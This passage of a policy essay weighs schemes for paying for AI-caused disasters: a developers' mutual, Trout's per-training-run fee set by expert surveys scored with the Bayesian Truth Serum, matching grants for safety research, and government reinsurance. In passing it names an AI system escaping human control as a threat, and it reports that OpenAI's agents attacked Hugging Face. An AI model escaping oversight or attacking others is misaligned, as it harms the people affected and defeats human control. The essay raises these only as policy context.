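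An antitrust exemption would have to be narrow. American law already exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust rules when states regulate it, but it doesn't exempt boycotts. If the mutual refused to insure a new developer, the developer's established competitors would in effect have shut it down. They might sincerely think it was dangerous, but they would also gain its customers. A government official could hear appeals, but would need enough expertise to judge whether the mutual was right.

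With only five member companies, a majority of three could set safety rules that suited their own models and were expensive for the other two. All five could also agree to overlook a weakness they share. Outside experts on the board would help, provided the members couldn't outvote or remove them.

The Los Angeles Times article argues that companies regulate themselves partly because they fear harsher government regulation if they don't. It also raises the concern that the American government can no longer make that threat convincingly. Without the threat, careful developers would probably join a voluntary mutual and reckless ones would stay out.

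### Paying for a reckless member

Suppose Atlas warns the other members that Brook is taking too many risks, but they do nothing and Brook causes the disaster. Atlas still pays $121 billion. Friedman's formula wouldn't reward Atlas's own safeguards either, because it is based on measures such as computing power and revenue.

Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans to the responsible company, and denying it government grants and some legal protections. These measures could work if rivals started paying while Brook was still in business. If Brook had to exhaust its assets first, the loans would be worth almost nothing.

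A mutual could deal with Brook earlier, by raising its premium each time an inspection went badly and eventually refusing to insure it. The careful members would also know in advance how much they could lose, since each policy would have a limit. This makes the mutual fairer to Atlas than Friedman's plan, but the limit also leaves much less money for victims.

Members would also need a way to deal with accusations that might be self-serving. Atlas competes with Brook, so its warning might be an honest concern, an attempt to delay a better product, or both. The mutual's own inspectors would be more believable, especially if they published their reasons.

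### How much the pool could pay

The mutual would pay only a small share of the losses from a large disaster. With Trout's minimum cover of $2 billion, it would pay less than 1% of the $300 billion loss in the example. He thinks a company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, even by combining several policies, and that would pay less than 7% of the loss.

Friedman's pool could be far larger, and its size would depend mostly on which companies belonged to it. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If each could pay $300 billion, as a rough guess, then with Anthropic's $226 billion and $100 billion for OpenAI, the six companies could pay about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI alone could pay about $326 billion.

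The $1.5 trillion figure is a generous upper limit. To raise it, the companies would have to give up everything they owned, including data centres that might have few buyers after an AI disaster. Some of them, such as Google, also own shares in others, so the total may count some assets twice. If these problems halved the total, the pool could pay for a loss of about $750 billion. That would cover Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon several times over, but not the trillion-dollar disaster in earlier examples.

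Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* puts the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States at an estimated $16 trillion and warns that an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. The pool's upper limit is less than a tenth of that. For losses above the limit, the whole industry would be judgment-proof, so developers' incentive to monitor each other would stop growing.

Trout accepts that nobody can insure against human extinction. He argues that preventing the disasters an insurer can pay for should also make the worst ones less likely, to the extent that they share causes. This is plausible when the cause is something like stolen model weights, which could lead to either a costly cyberattack or a pandemic. It is less plausible for an AI system that gives no warning before it escapes human control.

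## A government charge on training runs, spent on prevention

Even if AI developers covered each other's losses until they were all bankrupt, a large enough disaster would leave the government with most of the bill. Cristian Trout's 2024 proposal, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, would have the government charge developers for that risk before they take it, through a fee each time they train a large model. Some of the money would pay for research to make disasters less likely.

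### A fee for each training run

Any developer whose training run exceeded a set amount of computing would have to join the programme and pay a fee. In return, the government would pay damages the developer would otherwise owe. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a survey of experts would estimate how likely each one was. Trout doesn't give a formula, but multiplying the two estimates gives the expected loss, which is the natural fee.

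If a training run has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the fee is $10 billion. The table shows how much the fee depends on the probability.

| Estimated chance of a $10 trillion loss | Fee | Fee as a share of Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | 3% |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | 30% |
| 1% | $100 billion | 301% |

A developer that expected to earn $6 billion from a new model would train it only at the lowest of the three fees. Experts can easily disagree by a factor of ten about something that has never happened, so the survey's results could determine whether companies train frontier models at all.

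The fee is meant to improve on American nuclear indemnity fees, which rose with a reactor's power but not with the operator's carelessness. But Trout recommends basing it on "effective compute", the number of calculations in the training run multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. Respondents to his sample survey question estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing. If the survey covers only that, the fee will have the same flaw as the nuclear fees, because two developers that train equally large models will pay the same amount even if one has excellent safeguards and the other has none.

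The survey could include separate questions about each developer, and Trout mentions individual fees. The experts would then need to know a lot about what happens inside each company.

### Paying experts for surprising answers

It is hard to reward experts for good forecasts of a catastrophe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a promise to pay experts after a global catastrophe won't motivate them. An expert who can collect only if the world survives does best by reporting no risk.

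Trout would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It lets the government pay experts straight away, without waiting to see what happens. Each expert picks an answer from a list and predicts what share of the other experts will pick each answer. An answer's information score is

ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

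where the average is a geometric mean, which multiplies n predictions together and takes the nth root. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In this example, 40% of experts put the chance of disaster at 0.1%, but on average they had predicted that only 25% would.

| Chance of disaster | Share who gave this answer | Average predicted share | Information score |
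|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25% | 43% | −0.54 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 25% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 35% | 28% | 0.22 |

Experts can also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose Ana believes the chance is 0.1%. She assumes others have seen the same evidence, so she expects 40% of them to agree with her. She thinks people who disagree will predict a lower share, perhaps 20%, so the average prediction should be about 26%. Since she expects the true share to be higher than that, she expects her honest answer to score well. An expert who believes the chance is 1% can reason the same way and expect the best score from answering 1%.

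In theory, honesty is an equilibrium, which means that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The theory assumes that experts start with the same beliefs, update them like perfect statisticians, and form a group large enough that no single answer changes the shares much.

The multiple-choice format makes it hard to set fees precisely, because moving from one answer to the next in the table changes the fee tenfold. A longer list of answers would allow finer estimates, but fewer experts would choose each one.

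The scores also measure only whether an answer is surprisingly common. If every expert honestly underestimates the danger, the truth serum will still reward their answers, and the fee will be too low.

### Why a developer might lie

Trout wants developers to answer the survey because they know things that outsiders don't. They could also say how dangerous they think a model is without revealing how it works. Developers would have to take part in the latest survey before training a frontier model.

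But developers would help set their own fees. Suppose the agency averages the estimates of 100 respondents. If a developer believes the chance of a $10 trillion loss is 0.1% but reports 0.01%, it lowers its fee by $90 million. The truth serum would discourage this lie only if the developer earned at least $90 million more by answering honestly.

Trout suggests either making the rewards very large or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. He argues that ignoring it would put developers in a prisoner's dilemma. They could all pay less by agreeing to report low risks, but each would gain an advantage by raising its rivals' fees.

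This would give developers a reason to exaggerate. If a developer reported 1% instead of 0.1%, each rival would owe another $900 million per training run. The agency could prevent this by using the median answer, which one respondent can barely move. Trout would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. But both safeguards would also reduce the influence of a developer that knew about a serious danger and reported it honestly.

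Developers could also agree on their answers in advance. Trout would heavily fine those that did and reward whistleblowers. He would also ban participants from running their own surveys just before the official one, because the method fails if everyone already knows what the others think. If experts correctly predict that 40% will choose an answer, that answer scores ln(0.40/0.40), which is zero. Expert surveys published by other organisations could have the same effect, and banning those would be much harder.

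Lehmann describes an experiment on a related method, peer prediction, in which people recruited online played the same game repeatedly. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than the truth. A group paid a fixed amount answered more honestly. The researchers had made the game easy to exploit, but a few developers answering similar questions every year would also get plenty of practice.

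### What the experiments found

Trout acknowledges that the truth serum needs more testing, but cites *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) in support of it. In one experiment, 133 people said which items they recognised from a list of 72 names and terms, 24 of them fake. Some were told that honest answers scored higher on average and that the top-scoring third would earn $25. They claimed to recognise fewer fakes than the control group, even when they also earned 10 cents for each item they claimed to know.

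Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger experiment, described in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, in which people flipped a coin and earned a cent for each head they reported. They reported tails 43% of the time without the truth serum and 47% with it. Honest reports would have averaged 50%, so the method closed more than half of the gap.

The scores may have had little to do with this improvement. Frank and colleagues told participants that MIT researchers had helped develop an algorithm for detecting truth. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people their scores as they answered had no significant effect beyond that of telling them about the algorithm. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it reliably makes people more accurate. But a developer with $90 million at stake would probably hire a mathematician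 to check whether honesty paid.

In the most recent of these tests, reported in *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people whether they agreed with socially undesirable statements. They expected the truth serum to make people admit to more of these views, but people who answered under it admitted to fewer. The researchers had published their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a more flattering analysis afterwards. They concluded that the result cast "serious doubt" on the method as a way to get honest answers to sensitive questions.

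Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and doesn't yet recommend using any of them in policy, because the evidence is "sparse and weak". One study in the review found that the intimidation method made only women and inexperienced participants more honest, so it may not work on a panel of experienced AI experts. Participants in most of the experiments also reported things they already knew, such as whether they recognised a name, which provides little evidence about whether companies would reveal a probability that could cost them billions.

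A simpler method, reciprocal scoring, might work better. Forecasters earn more if their answers are close to another group's. Lehmann reports that in one trial of 1,284 people, this made forecasts about as accurate as paying people according to what actually happened. Respondents can understand the rule, but an expert with unusual information may withhold it if she doubts that the other group has it too.

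### What a compute threshold misses

Counting effective compute closes one loophole. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with a quarter of the calculations, the agency can multiply the developer's count by four. But a developer could still avoid the charge by downloading a published model and training it further in a run below the threshold. To catch this, the agency would have to add up all the computing that went into a model, including work by other companies.

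Some dangers appear only after training. A developer can make a model more capable by connecting it to new tools, giving it more time to work on a problem or running thousands of copies together. A one-off training fee would be the same whether ten employees used the model or anyone in the world could download it. The agency could charge again when a developer released a model widely, and charge the most for publishing its weights.

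A yearly survey would also probably be too infrequent. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold between surveys while the fee scale stayed the same.

Charging before training, unlike charging only at release, covers models that developers test or use internally, such as those behind the 2026 break-ins.

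### Matching grants for safety research

If the government saved $10 billion in fees to pay for a future disaster, the money would cover only a thousandth of a $10 trillion loss. Trout would instead spend the fees on programmes that serve the public, including safety research that could help developers reduce their fees. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money using a formula called quadratic financing.

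The formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the result:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one company's contribution. If four companies give $4 million each, the square roots are 2, which add up to 8, so the project gets $64 million. The companies provide $16 million and the government provides the rest.

| Contributions | Total for the project | Government's share |
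|---|---|---|
| One company gives $16 million | $16 million | Nothing |
| Two companies give $8 million each | $32 million | $16 million |
| Four companies give $4 million each | $64 million | $48 million |

The formula is meant to fix the free-rider problem. Suppose four developers would benefit equally from a new way to detect deception in AI models. A developer that spends a dollar on it gets only a quarter of the benefit, so it spends too little. Under the formula, if all four contribute equally, an extra dollar from one of them adds about $4 to the project, so that developer's quarter of the added benefit is worth about as much as the full benefit of one dollar.

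Under this formula, a developer could gain by posing as several companies. If it split its $16 million equally among 16 shell companies, the project would receive $256 million, of which taxpayers would provide $240 million. Officials could check who owned each contributor, but they would find it harder to stop real companies from agreeing to support each other's favourite projects. Trout recognises both problems and says the formula needs more testing.

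Developers would also have reason to choose research that impresses the experts who set their fees, which may not be the research that makes models safest. They might avoid a project likely to show that their current models are dangerous.

The matching grants would probably use only a small part of the money. Spending a single $10 billion fee this way would require four developers to contribute about $830 million each. The government would need other uses for the rest.

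### Which spending would prevent a disaster?

Spending the fees on safety research makes sense if the main danger is a model that escapes its developer's control. It does much less to stop a terrorist from using a model that works as intended. The table compares safety research with other ways to spend the fees.

| Use of the money | Before a disaster | After it starts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
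| Safety research | Makes models easier to control | Helps little | Reckless developers may ignore it |
| Independent testing | Finds dangerous models | Helps little | Someone needs the power to stop a release |
| Cyber defence | Fixes flaws before attackers use them | Backups shorten outages | Many organisations are slow to install fixes |
| Biodefence | Screening DNA orders makes it harder to build a virus | Early detection, masks and vaccines save lives | Stockpiles and factories are expensive to maintain |
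| Emergency response | Does little | Keeps food, power and hospitals available | People have already been hurt |

The clearest recent success is in cyber defence. After Anthropic gave some organisations early access to Claude Mythos, Firefox's developer used the model to help find security flaws and released 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. These fixes work even if nobody can trace an attack to the attacker or the AI developer, a problem that makes compensation so difficult. They also protect against attacks that don't involve AI.

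Biodefence has the same advantages, and a pandemic could cost far more than most cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone. Better air filters and faster vaccine production would help in the next natural pandemic even if no terrorist ever used AI to make a virus.

Testing is probably the cheapest item on the list, but without a licensing system or some other power to stop the release of a model that fails, the government would be paying to learn about a danger it couldn't prevent.

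Emergency response does the least to prevent disasters, though reserves of food and fuel may help a country recover from an attack that would otherwise keep killing people for months. Only research and testing offer much hope of preventing a disaster in which an AI system escapes human control.

Any of these programmes could also waste money. If the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster is 0.1%, spending $1 billion a year on prevention is worthwhile only if it removes at least a tenth of that risk. If the chance is 1%, it has to remove only a hundredth. The government would therefore need some idea of the probability to decide how much to charge and how much to spend. Measures that also help with ordinary hacking and disease are a safer choice, because their value depends less on that estimate.

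A prevention program funded only by training fees would have less money if the fees led developers to train fewer models. Vaccine factories would still cost as much to maintain, and dangerous models would remain in circulation. An agency that depended on the fees might also be reluctant to discourage training. Congress could reduce both problems by guaranteeing a basic budget from general taxes.

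### If the government covers the largest losses

Other proposals would keep private insurers and have the government cover only the largest losses. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers:

- Developers must buy private liability insurance.
- An industry pool pays for smaller losses that happen repeatedly.
- The government reinsures the rare, extreme losses.

Stetler hopes insurers would require good safety practices as a condition of cover, without what he considers brittle regulation or licences that depend on predicting the risks. But under his design, developers share the losses they could most easily pay themselves, while the public covers those most likely to exceed the developers' assets. American nuclear operators, by contrast, share the cost of large accidents before Congress decides on further help.

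In a 2026 paper, Trout and colleagues suggest a layered system closer to the nuclear model. Private insurers, a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds could pay for the lower layers, and the government would pay for losses above them. Employees of insurance companies, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper, although not every author endorses every claim.

Their best argument for a government backstop is that it could keep an economic panic from multiplying the damage. They warn that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of economic output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. Promising a backstop in advance might keep insurers in the market. In return, the government could demand measures such as better security, more transparency or regular payments towards prevention. It could also give insurers summary scores from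 classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, which no private company could produce.

Any cover can encourage carelessness, a danger known as moral hazard. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism insurance programme, which charges nothing in advance, has had this effect. The prospect of a free bailout also encourages carelessness, which Trout calls "charity hazard" in his 2025 article. By then he favoured making developers buy catastrophe insurance, partly because insurance is a mature industry and the alternatives seemed to recreate what already existed.

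In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected protecting developers from liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he accused AI companies of warning about a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield". "These labs need to take responsibility for themselves," he told CNBC, and said they could slow down whenever they wanted. He also blamed OpenAI's management for its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

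Bessent is right that a free liability shield would be a gift to developers. But even without one, a developer couldn't pay for a $10 trillion disaster, and victims would still ask the government for help. The government needs a way to charge developers for the risk it bears while leaving them liable.

Suppose a developer has $200 billion of assets and a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. A safety measure that halves that chance would be worth $5 billion to society. The table shows how much the measure would save the developer under four arrangements.

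| Who pays for the damage | Fee | Developer's saving from the safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, up to its assets | None | $0.1 billion |
| Government | Based only on computing | Nothing |
| Government | Based on the developer's own risk | $5 billion |
| Developer up to its assets, then government | Based on the developer's own risk | $5 billion |

The second row is the worst for safety because the developer pays the same fee whatever it does and owes nothing after a disaster. The last row is the best option. Keeping the developer liable lowers the fee only from $10 billion to $9.8 billion, so the government could refuse a liability shield and still charge for nearly all of the risk. The developer would also have a strong reason to prevent smaller disasters, such as a $15 billion cyberattack, even if the experts who set its fee had missed its carelessness.

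Trout would give his programme an expiry date or have developers take on more of the risk over time, so that public support didn't outlast its purpose. But Congress has kept renewing the terrorism programme, which was also supposed to be temporary, and let Superfund's levies lapse. If the fee expired while the government's promise stayed in force, taxpayers would have to pay.

### A price for extinction

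If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no claims to pay, so a fee for that risk would buy the developer no insurance. Trout says his fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax. Such a tax, like a charge on pollution, equals the harm that an activity is expected to impose on other people.

Calling it a tax doesn't make it useless, since the fee could still discourage dangerous training runs and pay for prevention.

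Setting the right rate would also be nearly impossible, because surveys can't reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance. At the earlier figure of about $114,000 trillion for eight billion deaths, a one-in-a-million chance would mean a fee of $114 billion, enough to stop almost every training run. A one-in-a-billion chance would mean a fee of $114 million, which a large developer would hardly notice.

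The charge also faces a moral objection, because it sells permission to risk everyone's lives. A pollution tax lets a factory keep polluting if its products are worth more than the damage, which is reasonable when each extra ton does a little harm. The people whom an AI developer puts at risk haven't agreed to any price, and they would get nothing if a catastrophe happened. A developer with Anthropic's $226 billion could pay the $114 billion fee and train the model anyway, so a government that believed the danger was real would have to forbid some training runs no matter how much the developer offered to pay.
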